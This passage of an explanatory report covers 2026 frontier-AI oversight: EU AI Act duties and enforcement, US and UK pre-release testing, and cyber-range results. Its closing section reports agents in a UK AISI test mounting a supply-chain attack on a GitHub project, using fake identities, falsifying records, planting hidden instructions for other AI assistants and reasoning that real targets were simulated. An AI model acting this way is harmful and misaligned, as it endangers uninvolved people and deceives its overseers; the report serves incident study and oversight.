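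| By 18 January | Notifies the Commission, with any argument that the model is an exception | Act |
| By 15 February | Approves its safety framework, four weeks after notifying | Code |
| By 22 February | Gives the AI Office the full framework | Code |
| February to April | Trains the model and runs light tests at points it chose in advance | Code |
| 19 April to 14 May | Holds a public call for outside evaluators | Code, as an example of an adequate search |
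| 24 May to 18 June | Gives the evaluators 20 business days to test the model | Code, as a suggested period |
| By 30 June | Appoints an EU representative, finishes its documentation, copyright policy and training summary, and completes the full risk assessment | Act and code |
| 1 July | Releases the model and sends the AI Office the model report | Code |
| By 22 July | Sends the full report, if the AI Office accepted an interim one on 1 July | Code |
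| By 1 January 2028 | Updates the report, if the model has changed and is still among its most capable | Code |
| By 1 July 2028 | Reviews its framework | Code |

The easiest mistake is to wait until the model crosses the threshold before notifying. At a steady pace, the training run passes 10^25 operations in early March, but the company has known since January that it would, so a notification in March would be about six weeks late.

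If staff discover on 10 September 2027 that the model has broken into another company's network, the first report is due by 15 September and an update by 13 October. If the developer resolves the incident on 20 October, its final report is due by 19 December.

If the company had not signed the code, it would still have to notify the Commission, appoint a representative, write the documentation and manage the risks. But it would have no agreed list of steps to point to, and the AI Office could ask it to explain why its own steps were enough.

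### The duties compared with the Seoul commitments

| Subject | Seoul commitments, 2024 | AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Before release; during training "as appropriate" | Throughout the model's life, with a full assessment before release |
| Thresholds | The company sets them | The company sets them, but they must be measurable and cover four named risks |
| Halting | No development or release if the company can't keep risk below its threshold | No development, release or use unless the company judges the risk acceptable and justifies this to the AI Office |
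| Security | The company explains how it will protect unreleased weights | Protection against at least insiders and a defined outside attacker |
| Outside testing | "As appropriate" | Required, with two exceptions |
| Governments' access to information | More detail for the home government, "as appropriate" | Framework and model report for the AI Office, with almost no redactions |
| Public information | The framework and any changes to it, with exceptions for risk and commercial secrets | A summary of the framework and model report, where managing the risk requires it |
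| Incidents | No duty to report | First report within 2 to 15 days |
| Changes to the framework | The company publishes the change and its reasons | The company records the change and its reasons, and sends the new version to the AI Office |
| Penalty | None | Fines |

Almost every European duty is more specific than its Seoul counterpart. The exception is public information, where the Seoul companies promised more.

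Anthropic has dropped its own pledge to pause unilaterally, but it is still a signatory of the code, and the halting rule bars it from proceeding with a model if it finds the risks unacceptable. The rule may constrain Anthropic less than the old pledge did, because Anthropic defines "acceptable" for itself. But it would have to defend that definition to a regulator that can fine it.

### Does the code only write down existing practice?

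The code's safety chapter largely formalises existing practice. Before the code existed, leading companies were already testing for dangerous capabilities they had chosen and linking safeguards to the results. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the chapter as a minimum standard of practice. Because the code lets companies set their own risk tiers, it can't force a careless company to choose strict ones, though the AI Office can question its choice.

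The strongest evidence that the code did more than describe existing practice concerns timing and outside scrutiny. A signatory must now give the AI Office a complete report on release day, or at most three weeks later, which is sooner than Google managed with Gemini 2.5 Pro. The code also requires testers to be at least as skilled as the people likely to misuse a model, whereas several companies' own frameworks had not promised to draw out a model's full abilities at all. The rule on outside evaluators clearly went beyond what companies were doing too, since truly independent reviews were still rare a year later.

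Three months after OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, the code also made harmful manipulation one of the four risks that every signatory must assess.

Samwald and colleagues tried to keep the code's requirements from staying fixed at 2025 standards. They define best practice as what developers of these models accept, and the state of the art as going beyond that. Signatories agree that they will often need to meet at least the state of the art, so a test that was good enough in 2025 may not be good enough in 2027, even if the text has not changed.

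The code copied its structure from the companies but, on balance, asked for more disclosure and outside testing than most of them had offered. How much practice has changed is harder to judge, because the reports go to the AI Office under confidentiality rules. Outsiders can see which companies signed, but usually not whether their evaluators got their 20 days.

### What the AI Office can do

The Commission's powers range from mild to strong, and it doesn't have to start with the mildest. It can hold a "structured dialogue" with a developer, a formal conversation about the developer's testing and safeguards. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, it can demand the developer's documentation and any other information it needs to check compliance.

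*Article 92* also allows the European Commission to test the model itself when the documents are not enough to judge compliance, or when the AI Office wants to investigate systemic risks. The Commission can appoint independent experts to run the tests.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), which took effect on 10 August 2026, allows the Commission to ask for source code, model weights and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging so that the company can't watch the tests. UK AISI's requests to developers in 2024 did not include model weights.

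When choosing an expert, the Commission must consider any contracts the candidate has had with a developer over at least the previous 12 months. This protects independence, but it may also count against many of the most experienced people, since much of their experience comes from working for developers.

If a test raises serious concern, the Commission can require the developer to reduce the risk. Under Article 93 of the EU AI Act, it can also require a developer to restrict a model's sale, withdraw it or recall it. In urgent cases, the Commission can keep a model off the market before opening formal proceedings if there is an apparent breach and a risk of serious damage.

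Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, according to WSGR Data Advisor (2026). The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a developer with €10 billion in turnover could face a fine of up to €300 million. Before imposing a fine, the Commission must send the company its preliminary findings and allow at least 21 days for a reply of up to 50 pages. The Commission has five years from the conduct to act, and certain steps, such as a request for information, restart that period.

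Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reported that only 36 people worked in the unit that evaluates models.

### The first months of enforcement

The basic duties applied from 2 August 2025, and the powers to demand information and test models from 2 August 2026, as lawmakers had originally planned. EU lawmakers amended the Act in 2026 through a package called the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Commission's online edition labels the amended passages, and it labels none on its pages about the classification of models, the basic duties or these powers. The Act gives developers until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line.

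The AI Office had used the intervening year to talk informally with developers about their methods. The European Commission called these talks its "first tool of choice" and said that in this respect "nothing changes in August". The summer's break-ins by OpenAI's and Anthropic's models came after that statement.

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to the lawyer Andreas Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mondaq's law firm article *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August, but that must be too late, because Borak (2026) reported the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*.

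One set of requests went to developers of some of the most advanced models and covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a proper summary of their training data and had not taken part in the informal talks. Most of the requests were therefore about copyright and transparency, which the headlines about hacking tended to obscure.

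The Commission did not name the recipients when it confirmed the requests on 1 September, as Boursorama's *Après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations à des dizaines d'entreprises* (2026) reported. In October Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, told news agencies that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies were among the recipients, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). She added that a company that calls its system very dangerous should not put it on the market.

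On 6 November the AI Office asked OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about how many incidents there had been, which models were involved and which incidents had happened in Europe. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) quotes Virkkunen as saying that the companies had reported incidents, but that the Commission lacked an overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She thought the companies themselves sometimes didn't know what their agents were doing. This gap in the companies' knowledge is the weak point in the reporting deadlines, and the AI Office encountered it within three months.

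Virkkunen also told reporters that the Act obliges developers of very capable models to use outside experts. That requirement comes more from the code than from the Act, so the statement is more accurate for OpenAI and Anthropic, which signed the code, than for Meta, which did not. Borak lists Meta among the companies whose models were involved in the summer's hacking incidents.

Constantin (2026), in *'AI must remain under human direction'*, reported in October that lawyers were disputing whether the Act covers those incidents. The Act regulates models that companies put on the European market, but an OpenAI model that attacked Hugging Face during a test had not been released. The Commission could answer that it treats some internal use as putting a model on the market, and that signatories of the code agreed to manage and report risks throughout a model's life, including during development.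 But a court could find that a voluntary code can't extend a law. In November Virkkunen was still describing a formal investigation as a possible next step.

The same question matters for models that a developer does not release to the public, such as the first Mythos model, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations. If nobody in Europe can use a model, its developer can argue that there is nothing on the European market to test. etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was building secure facilities to test the most advanced models itself and was in close contact with Anthropic and OpenAI about this. The Commission gave no details when asked about particular models and their availability in the EU, so it was not publicly known whether the AI Office had gained access to Mythos.

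## Testing before release, 2026

UK AISI has none of the AI Office's legal powers. It tested Mythos before release because Anthropic let it. American officials also needed developers' permission. Until spring 2026 they had announced testing agreements with only two developers, OpenAI and Anthropic. By early June they had agreements with five, and President Trump had signed an order inviting developers to show the government their models most capable of hacking early.

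### Why Mythos Preview changed minds in Washington

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and gave it only to selected organisations, so that they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a similar tool. The company backed this work with an initiative worth more than $100 million, according to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped?*, a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress.

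Until then, the Trump administration had mostly tried to remove rules on AI. Now an American company was refusing to sell its best model because of what it could do to computer networks, which intelligence and security agencies deal with every day. The House Republican Policy Committee warned in its *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security EO One Pager* (2026) that such models can find unknown flaws, write working attacks and carry out complex operations with minimal human input. CAISI announced its new agreements four weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and Trump signed his order four weeks after that.

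The order's design suggests that Mythos may have caused the change, though the timing doesn't prove it. The order gives "trusted partners" early access to dangerous models so that they can strengthen critical infrastructure, which is close to what Anthropic had just done voluntarily.

Some people thought Anthropic was exaggerating, pointing out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks and that no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's launch. The comparison is also a reason for governments to test more widely. If a second company can match a restricted model within about a month, the first company's caution gains very little time.

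### CAISI's agreements of May 2026

On 5 May CAISI announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements to fit the commerce secretary's directives and the administration's AI Action Plan. MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI* identifies the partners in those earlier agreements as OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies CAISI named did not include Meta or Amazon.

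The agreements cover testing before and after a model's public release, as well as joint research. CAISI says developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which is the access a sound capability evaluation needs. That wording leaves open whether every developer does so for every model.

Evaluators can also work in classified environments, which lets them use secret information without revealing it to the developer or the public. Staff from other agencies may take part, and they regularly give feedback through the TRAINS Taskforce, a group of government experts on AI and national security that CAISI convenes. Several agencies can therefore scrutinize a company's models through one office, which should reduce the overlapping tests that developers complain about.

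CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by then, including some of unreleased leading models. Like UK AISI's early totals, the figure includes tests of models already on the market.

Most of what outsiders would want to know about this testing is secret. CAISI did not name the unreleased models, report what it found in them or say how long it had them. It listed "driving voluntary product improvements" among the purposes of the agreements but gave no example of a company changing a product. In 2024, it and UK AISI had published long reports on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1 that included scores and admitted faults. Classified testing probably produces better evidence about the worst dangers, but the public can no longer judge that evidence.

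### The executive order, step by step

Trump signed the order on 2 June. It is number 14409, and its full text is the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. Much of it concerns the defence of government networks. Section 3 concerns new models, and there the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which is the American signals intelligence agency, and the civilian cybersecurity agency CISA had 60 days to set up a process, consulting several other offices. It works like this:

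1. A developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. Nothing in the order obliges it to ask.
2. Officials assess the model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark. They also decide how high a result makes a model "covered", and they share their assessments with developers "as appropriate".
3. The NSA director makes the decision, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others.
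4. If the model is covered, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to other trusted partners. The government accepts conditions on confidentiality, security, intellectual property and insider risk.
5. The developer and the government together choose the trusted partners, who receive the model early.

Suppose a developer wants to give a covered model to its partners on 1 October. Under the framework, the government would get access on 1 September at the earliest. The 30 days are a maximum, so officials might get only a week. The period ends when the partners get the model. The order sets no limit on the time between partner access and public release, so the whole delay could be much longer than a month.

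The scope is narrow enough to exclude a model that is excellent at biology but poor at hacking, even if biologists were worried about it. The government would have to examine such a model under CAISI's agreements instead.

No step in the process lets an official approve or refuse a release. Section 3 says that nothing in it authorises a mandatory licence, preclearance or permit for developing or releasing AI models. The order creates no rights enforceable against the government in court, so a developer could not use it to hold officials to the 30 days.

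In the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so no qualified outsider could catch a mistake. Liu proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, assess the standards, while cleared agencies keep the final decision. These centres take no money from the developers they would assess, but they work under contract to the Department of Defense, which includes the NSA, so they would be more independent of the companies than of the government. Their review would still be better than having no second opinion.

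### From a 90-day draft to an unpublished framework

Trump had planned to sign the AI executive order in May. He called off the ceremony at the last minute, reportedly after several technology executives objected, and told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it. I postponed it," according to SiliconANGLE's *Trump signs scaled-back version of AI executive order* (2026).

Pompilio (2026), in *White House Releases Executive Order on AI*, calls the final order nearly identical to the draft that Politico published on 22 May. *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR, finds two notable changes. The order brings in the commerce secretary, whereas the draft went straight to the director of NIST. The maximum period of government access also fell from 90 days to 30, though some in the industry had wanted 14.

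The most likely explanation for the shorter window is pressure from the executives, although Trump never said which aspects he disliked. Their case was reasonable. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 Sol on 26 June and released its successor, Astra, 69 days later, so a 90-day hold could have lasted longer than a model's time as the company's top model. But UK AISI's full expert testing takes several weeks, so 30 days is enough only if the developer hands over the model on the first day with working tools and few safeguards.

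The agencies' deadline for the framework was 1 August. CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* reported that on 3 August a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished it and would discuss it with companies the next day, but gave no details. The developers presumably know what they are being asked to do. The public has only the order, which doesn't specify what score makes a model covered or what qualifies a company as a trusted partner. In October, Liu was still asking for published criteria for partners.

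It is also unclear whether the NSA has designated any model. OpenAI's three announcements about Astra in August and September discuss the company's own Critical rating at length but do not mention a government designation.

### What UK AISI found

The British institute published far more. Its 2026 results come mostly from "cyber ranges", simulated company networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack. UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* explains that the institute built them because the older challenges, in which a model finds a hidden piece of text, test one skill at a time, while a real intrusion takes dozens of connected steps.

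The older challenges were already becoming too easy. In October 2024, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about a third of the apprentice-level challenges. Mythos Preview succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level challenges, which no model had solved before April 2025.

The first range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network that the institute thinks would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16. Mythos Preview failed on a second range, Cooling Tower, which simulates industrial equipment. It got stuck in the range's ordinary office systems, so the failure is weak evidence of how well it can attack industrial ones.

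In May, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported on a later version of the same model. That version finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10, while GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. The gain between the two versions is a concrete example of the risk of testing mostly early copies, which UK AISI had considered doing in 2024.

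In the same post the institute estimates how quickly models' hacking ability is growing. It measures each challenge by the time a human expert would need, then works out how long a task can be before a model's success rate falls below 80%. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 that length was 16 minutes. In November 2025 the institute estimated that the length doubled every eight months, or grew a little under threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then exceeded both trends by so much that the tests could barely measure them. Only six challenges were eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

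The institute needed a harder test, so it spent five months on Zero Energy, working with the American security firm SpecterOps and with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC). The range imitates a company that does sensitive research. The range has much stronger defences than The Last Ones, and nobody planted a way in. The model's task was to gain administrative control of the research systems. The institute predicted that no model released in 2026 would succeed, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*.

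The institute published the results on 1 December. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded on all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra on all 11 that ran to the end. An unrelated technical fault cut short one more GPT-6 Astra attempt. A typical successful attack took GPT-6.2 Astra about 15 hours and cost $168, compared with about 43 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra.

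| Model | Range | Attempts | Successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April version | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | The Last Ones | 10 | 6 |
| Mythos Preview, later version | Cooling Tower | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | The Last Ones | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Zero Energy | Number not reported | 0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | Zero Energy | 12, of which 11 finished | 11 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Zero Energy | 12 | 12 |

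Three successes in only ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, so the table isn't enough to rank GPT-5.5 against the first version of Mythos Preview. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are more informative, since a true rate below about 74% would be very surprising.

The limits of Zero Energy matter more than the statistics. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists them:

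- The models ran without their safeguards against misuse.
- Automated protection was running, but no security team, human or AI, was watching or responding.
- One of Windows' protections was switched off because it didn't work well in the simulation, and the software lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.
- The network was small, held no real users, and used no cloud services, which most real organisations rely on.
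- A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems at the start than the testers intended, though no passwords.

The last of these is the most awkward, because the result shows what the models can do once they are partly inside and is weaker evidence that they could get there from the open internet. UK AISI plans to test the two starting positions separately. The result could also understate what the models can do, since the institute warned that a larger budget, better tools or a human guide could all improve their performance. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker.

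Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of British company networks by themselves. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, he reasoned partly that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones. He did not take the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended organisation, or that it could evade a capable security team. He also expects freely downloadable models with similar skills during 2027, and safeguards are much easier to remove from those.

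### Whether the results changed any decision

A bad test result could change a model's release, its safeguards or the developer's own risk rating. The evidence for each of these effects differs, and it is weaker than one would expect from the number of tests.

The clearest change to a release came in June. OpenAI had planned to launch its GPT-5.6 models broadly, but after it showed the American government its plans and the models' capabilities, officials asked it to start with a small group of partners. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) confirms that the company agreed and told the government who the partners were. OpenAI's own framework did not require the limited release, because the company had rated Sol below its Critical threshold for hacking. In OpenAI's tests on two widely used browsers, Sol found flaws but did not produce a complete attack on its own.

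It isn't clear whether a government test prompted the request. TechSpot reports that the concerns came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, White House offices that don't test models. Officials may have seen CAISI's results, or only OpenAI's presentation.

Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 show that a test score alone does not determine how a developer releases a model. In the results UK AISI had published by the end of May, GPT-5.5 and the first version of Mythos Preview had each finished The Last Ones, a cyber range, in 3 of 10 attempts. Anthropic limited its model to a selected group, while OpenAI launched GPT-5.5. Both decisions may have been defensible, since cyber ranges do not measure safeguards, and a company that trusts its safeguards can release a model whose raw abilities worry it. But these results would disappoint a government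 that hoped to predict release decisions from capability tests.

Outside tests have mostly confirmed OpenAI's own risk ratings. OpenAI raised Astra to Critical based on its own benchmarks and its own experts' work. It had promised on 7 August to work with government agencies on testing the model, but it cited no government results when it announced the rating on 1 September. The security firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but in *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* it judged that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems. Three months later, both Astra models solved UK AISI's Zero Energy and Sol did not. OpenAI did not design that test, and the result fits its earlier decision to rate Astra above Sol.

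UK AISI's tests have a better record of changing safeguards, because OpenAI and Anthropic both described fixes they made after the institutes' work in 2025. The 2026 evidence is vaguer. TRT Haber's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zeka modeli* reports that, according to OpenAI, UK AISI tested a version of GPT-6.2 Astra before release, and the public version had stricter protections against risky hacking help and extra vetting for wider access. OpenAI did not say it added these safeguards because of the institute's results, and it probably would have added them anyway, since it had already built similar ones for the first Astra.

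Some test findings are published too late to affect a launch. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September and called it better aligned than Sol, partly because it triggered about half as many warnings of serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal programming tasks. UK AISI did not publish its finding about Astra's unsanctioned attacks in simulations until 28 September, so for 25 days users had only OpenAI's more reassuring result. Both results can be true because the tasks were different.

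The institute's results have most visibly affected governments. The NCSC told organisations to treat any analysis of their hacking risks from 2025 or earlier as probably out of date. The British prime minister received the Zero Energy results before his speech of 30 November on keeping humans in control of AI.

### When a voluntary review is hard to refuse

In *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), the law firm Ropes & Gray calls the order a voluntary framework "with mandatory implications". The firm observes that the order is voluntary in form but creates lasting mechanisms, including NSA benchmarks and a review window that the government manages. A company that skips the review after its rivals have accepted it would have to explain that choice to customers and to the government as a buyer.

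Events in June made the objection much more concrete. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in the week after Trump signed the order. Fable 5, a version for the general public, used the same underlying model with more safeguards. On 12 June the company received an export control directive to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States and its own foreign employees. In response, it switched off both models for every customer. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive gave no specific details of the security concern. Anthropic understood that officials had learned of a bypass method, presumably for the model's safeguards.

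A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). CAISI is part of that department, so a developer that voluntarily gives CAISI an unreleased model is dealing with a department that has shown it can take a product off the market in an evening.

The executive order's promise did not help Anthropic, because it covers only whether Section 3 authorises compulsory licensing and does not stop officials from using their powers under other laws. Two weeks later, the government let Anthropic supply Mythos 5 to some trusted American organisations, as TechCentral's *US government puts GPT-5.6 behind closed doors* reported. The same day, OpenAI announced that it had accepted the government's request on GPT-5.6.

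OpenAI called its limited launch a short-term step and "the strongest path to broader availability in the coming weeks", which suggests it expected refusing to take longer. It added that such a process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users, including the people who defend networks. Sam Altman, its chief executive, did not object to extensive testing but said "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers". According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*, both OpenAI and Anthropic had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public, so it was a bad time for either to have a dispute with the US government.

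Accounts differ on how much the government chose which customers got access. OpenAI wrote that it had told officials which partners were taking part. The Next Web (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that the government approved access customer by customer, and calls this the first American frontier model launched under a government-managed access list, a step beyond the order. If Bloomberg is right, the government ran something close to a licensing system for a few weeks, without a law that set the criteria for approval or gave OpenAI a way to appeal.

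The government's legal answer is that the order lets developers decide whether to take part, limits the access period, protects trade secrets and disclaims any licensing power. Officials also reportedly make a practical argument, that a staggered release gives intelligence agencies time to spot threats before criminals and hostile governments get the model. This argument is strong, as Zero Energy later showed, because a company needs time to repair a flaw in its network, and an attacker with a copy of the right model may need only 15 hours. But it justifies a delay better than it justifies an informal one, because officials could have the same head start under published rules that named the trigger, the time limit and the person responsible.

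Although Anthropic had more reason than anyone to complain about government intervention, it said that officials should be able to block unsafe deployments through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts", as quoted in EIN Presswire's *Did the US Order Anthropic to Suspend Claude Fable 5* (2026). OpenAI wanted a repeatable process for future releases. The August framework may provide one, but only the companies and the agencies can check whether it does.

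## The testing incident at the British institute, 2026

The case for giving governments early access to dangerous models depends on government testers being able to keep those models under control. In late July 2026, UK AISI failed to control AI agents in one of its hacking tests, and over four days they took 19 actions against people and organisations that had nothing to do with the test. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project. The attempts failed, largely because the people it targeted were careful.

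### How the institute set up the test

UK AISI was comparing a new cyber range with an existing one. It asked seven models to find protected data in the simulated networks, and ran the test 122 times. UK AISI's *Incident Report* explains that staff had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. They had also connected the agents to the live internet to let them download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker.

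Both settings were common among evaluators. The institute had accepted the risk of internet access with earlier, weaker models, and it admits it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough". It had some warning. According to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*, UK AISI compared its incident to one that OpenAI had disclosed on 21 July, four days before the first action in the British test. On 23 July, UK AISI published lessons from its attempts to defeat the monitors that frontier companies use internally, but its own test had no monitor built to watch the agents as they worked.

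The institute also hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone, because it assumed that models with alignment training didn't need that instruction. In some runs, a faulty prompt led the agent to believe, wrongly, that it could not solve the task within the rules. That may have pushed agents towards stranger methods, but it can't be the whole explanation, since some agents misbehaved in runs with correct instructions.

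### What the agents did

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

The table does not show that Mythos 5 does this about a fifth of the time, because most of the actions belonged to one sustained effort by a single agent. The runs also influenced each other. One agent left public messages offering to cooperate with others on the same task, and later agents found and reused the accounts it had left behind.

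The main effort was a supply-chain attack, in which an attacker corrupts software that other people rely on. The agent chose an open-source project on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and proposed a change that contained malicious code. It then used several fake identities to press the person who maintains the project to accept the change. When a GitHub user publicly identified the code as malicious, the agent altered the record, called the harmful part an accident and organised more fake support, The Record reported. It also wrote to real people and left hidden instructions for other people's AI coding assistants.

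Nobody had asked the agent to deceive anyone. The institute describes the deception as a by-product of the agent pursuing a hard task, and had never seen this kind of behaviour aimed at real people.

The agents used a connection that the testers had left open on purpose. They did not break out of the test environment or attack the institute's own systems. In the incidents that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed the same summer, by contrast, models reached the internet from environments that were supposed to be closed.

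### Detection and harm

On the morning of 28 July, the institute's security team noticed data leaving a test system through a network that hides where traffic comes from. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found the malicious code on GitHub. Within an hour of the alert they had ended every run, isolated the machines and cut internal access to the most capable models.

The response was quick, but the first unsanctioned action had taken place on 25 July. General security monitoring detected unusual traffic from one agent. Without this, the institute might have learned of the attack from its targets.

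UK AISI found no resulting real-world harm "to the best of our knowledge", according to its technical report (quoted in Willison, 2026). The maintainer rejected the code. A member of the public who suspected it was malicious opened it, but in an isolated environment made for that purpose. The institute concedes that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and more because of human vigilance than any technical barrier.

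"No harm" is also a slightly generous summary, because a maintainer who had never agreed to be in an experiment had to fend off a group of invented people. GitHub also confirmed that the agents had broken its terms of service. The institute worked with GitHub to remove what the agents had left and notify the users they had contacted, and it contacted other affected parties itself. It then began searching old tests for similar behaviour it might have missed, and had scanned about 40,000 transcripts by the time iTnews reported on the incident.

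### Whose responsibility was it?

The institute controlled the network connection, the task, the instructions and the monitoring. A closed network would have prevented Mythos 5 from reaching the maintainer, however badly the model behaved.

The developers controlled how they trained their models, whether testers could switch the filters off, and what they told testers about how a model tended to behave. Training evidently mattered, because in the same test one model took 17 unsanctioned actions and five others took none. Anthropic's checks before release had not revealed how badly Mythos 5 could behave, so the company could not have fully warned the institute.

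The institute bears more of the blame, though, because safety testers have to assume that a model may misbehave. UK AISI (2026) accepted this in October, writing that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether they behave as expected".

The institute wrote in August that the models were not commercially available in the configurations it had used. This is less reassuring for Mythos 5 than for GPT-5.6 Sol because, as iTnews points out, the selected organisations with access to Mythos 5 receive it without Fable 5's filters. Some customers may therefore have been using something fairly close to the model the institute tested.

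No international framework specified what UK AISI should do. The Hiroshima code and the European code of practice set out duties for developers, but none for a government institute that tests a developer's model. UK AISI voluntarily published its account on 4 August, a week after discovering the incident. Help Net Security's *AI agent deception moves from theory to reality in UK cyber tests* noted that people were still debating who would be liable if such a test did cause harm.

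### What the two investigations found

UK AISI and Anthropic published separate analyses of the incident on 23 October, though Kumari calls this a joint review in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. The two organisations shared findings, and a few researchers on each side could read the unredacted transcripts. The institute also began giving the transcripts to METR for an independent review.

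In August, the institute could not tell to what extent the agent had understood that its targets were real. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tried to find out by replaying the attack in a simulation with no internet access, as they report in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*.

When an agent's record of its work grows too long, software replaces the record with a summary, and the agent continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 statements indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They then let the model continue from the edited summary, and separately asked it whether an attack would hurt anyone.

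With about four added statements, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was outside the task. With all 16 statements, it continued the attack in every run. The researchers then added a section with explicit instructions not to attack, and it went ahead with the attack in 3 of 25 runs.

Mythos 5 often justified its actions by concluding that the maintainer was part of the exercise. Järviniemi and colleagues found 15 kinds of bad argument in its reasoning, all favouring the conclusion that the target was simulated. In 90% of its answers, Mythos 5 cited as evidence a file that the project kept for an AI coding assistant, although plenty of real programmers keep one. In 12%, it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the world was fake. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded conclusions that let the model finish its task.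 They acknowledge that their evidence for the cause is indirect, because they could not see how Anthropic had trained the model.

Anthropic's analysis supports much of this. Kumari reports that Mythos 5 started the GitHub attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models. The British researchers found that other models often continued the attack too, even after writing that it would do harm. The two results are compatible if a model is more likely to continue an attack already under way than to start one.

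The institute wrote 100 simulated hacking tasks and counted how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason given when it did not |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Outside the task, or harmful |
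| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Outside the task, or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

The last column matters as much as the percentages. GPT-5.5 never attacked, but mainly because it expected the attack to fail, so its zero is less reassuring than Opus 5.5's. Opus 4.8's figure may be too low, since it usually ran out of room before the test ended. Astra stated in 89% of its runs that its tools were returning made-up results, so it might behave differently on a real network.

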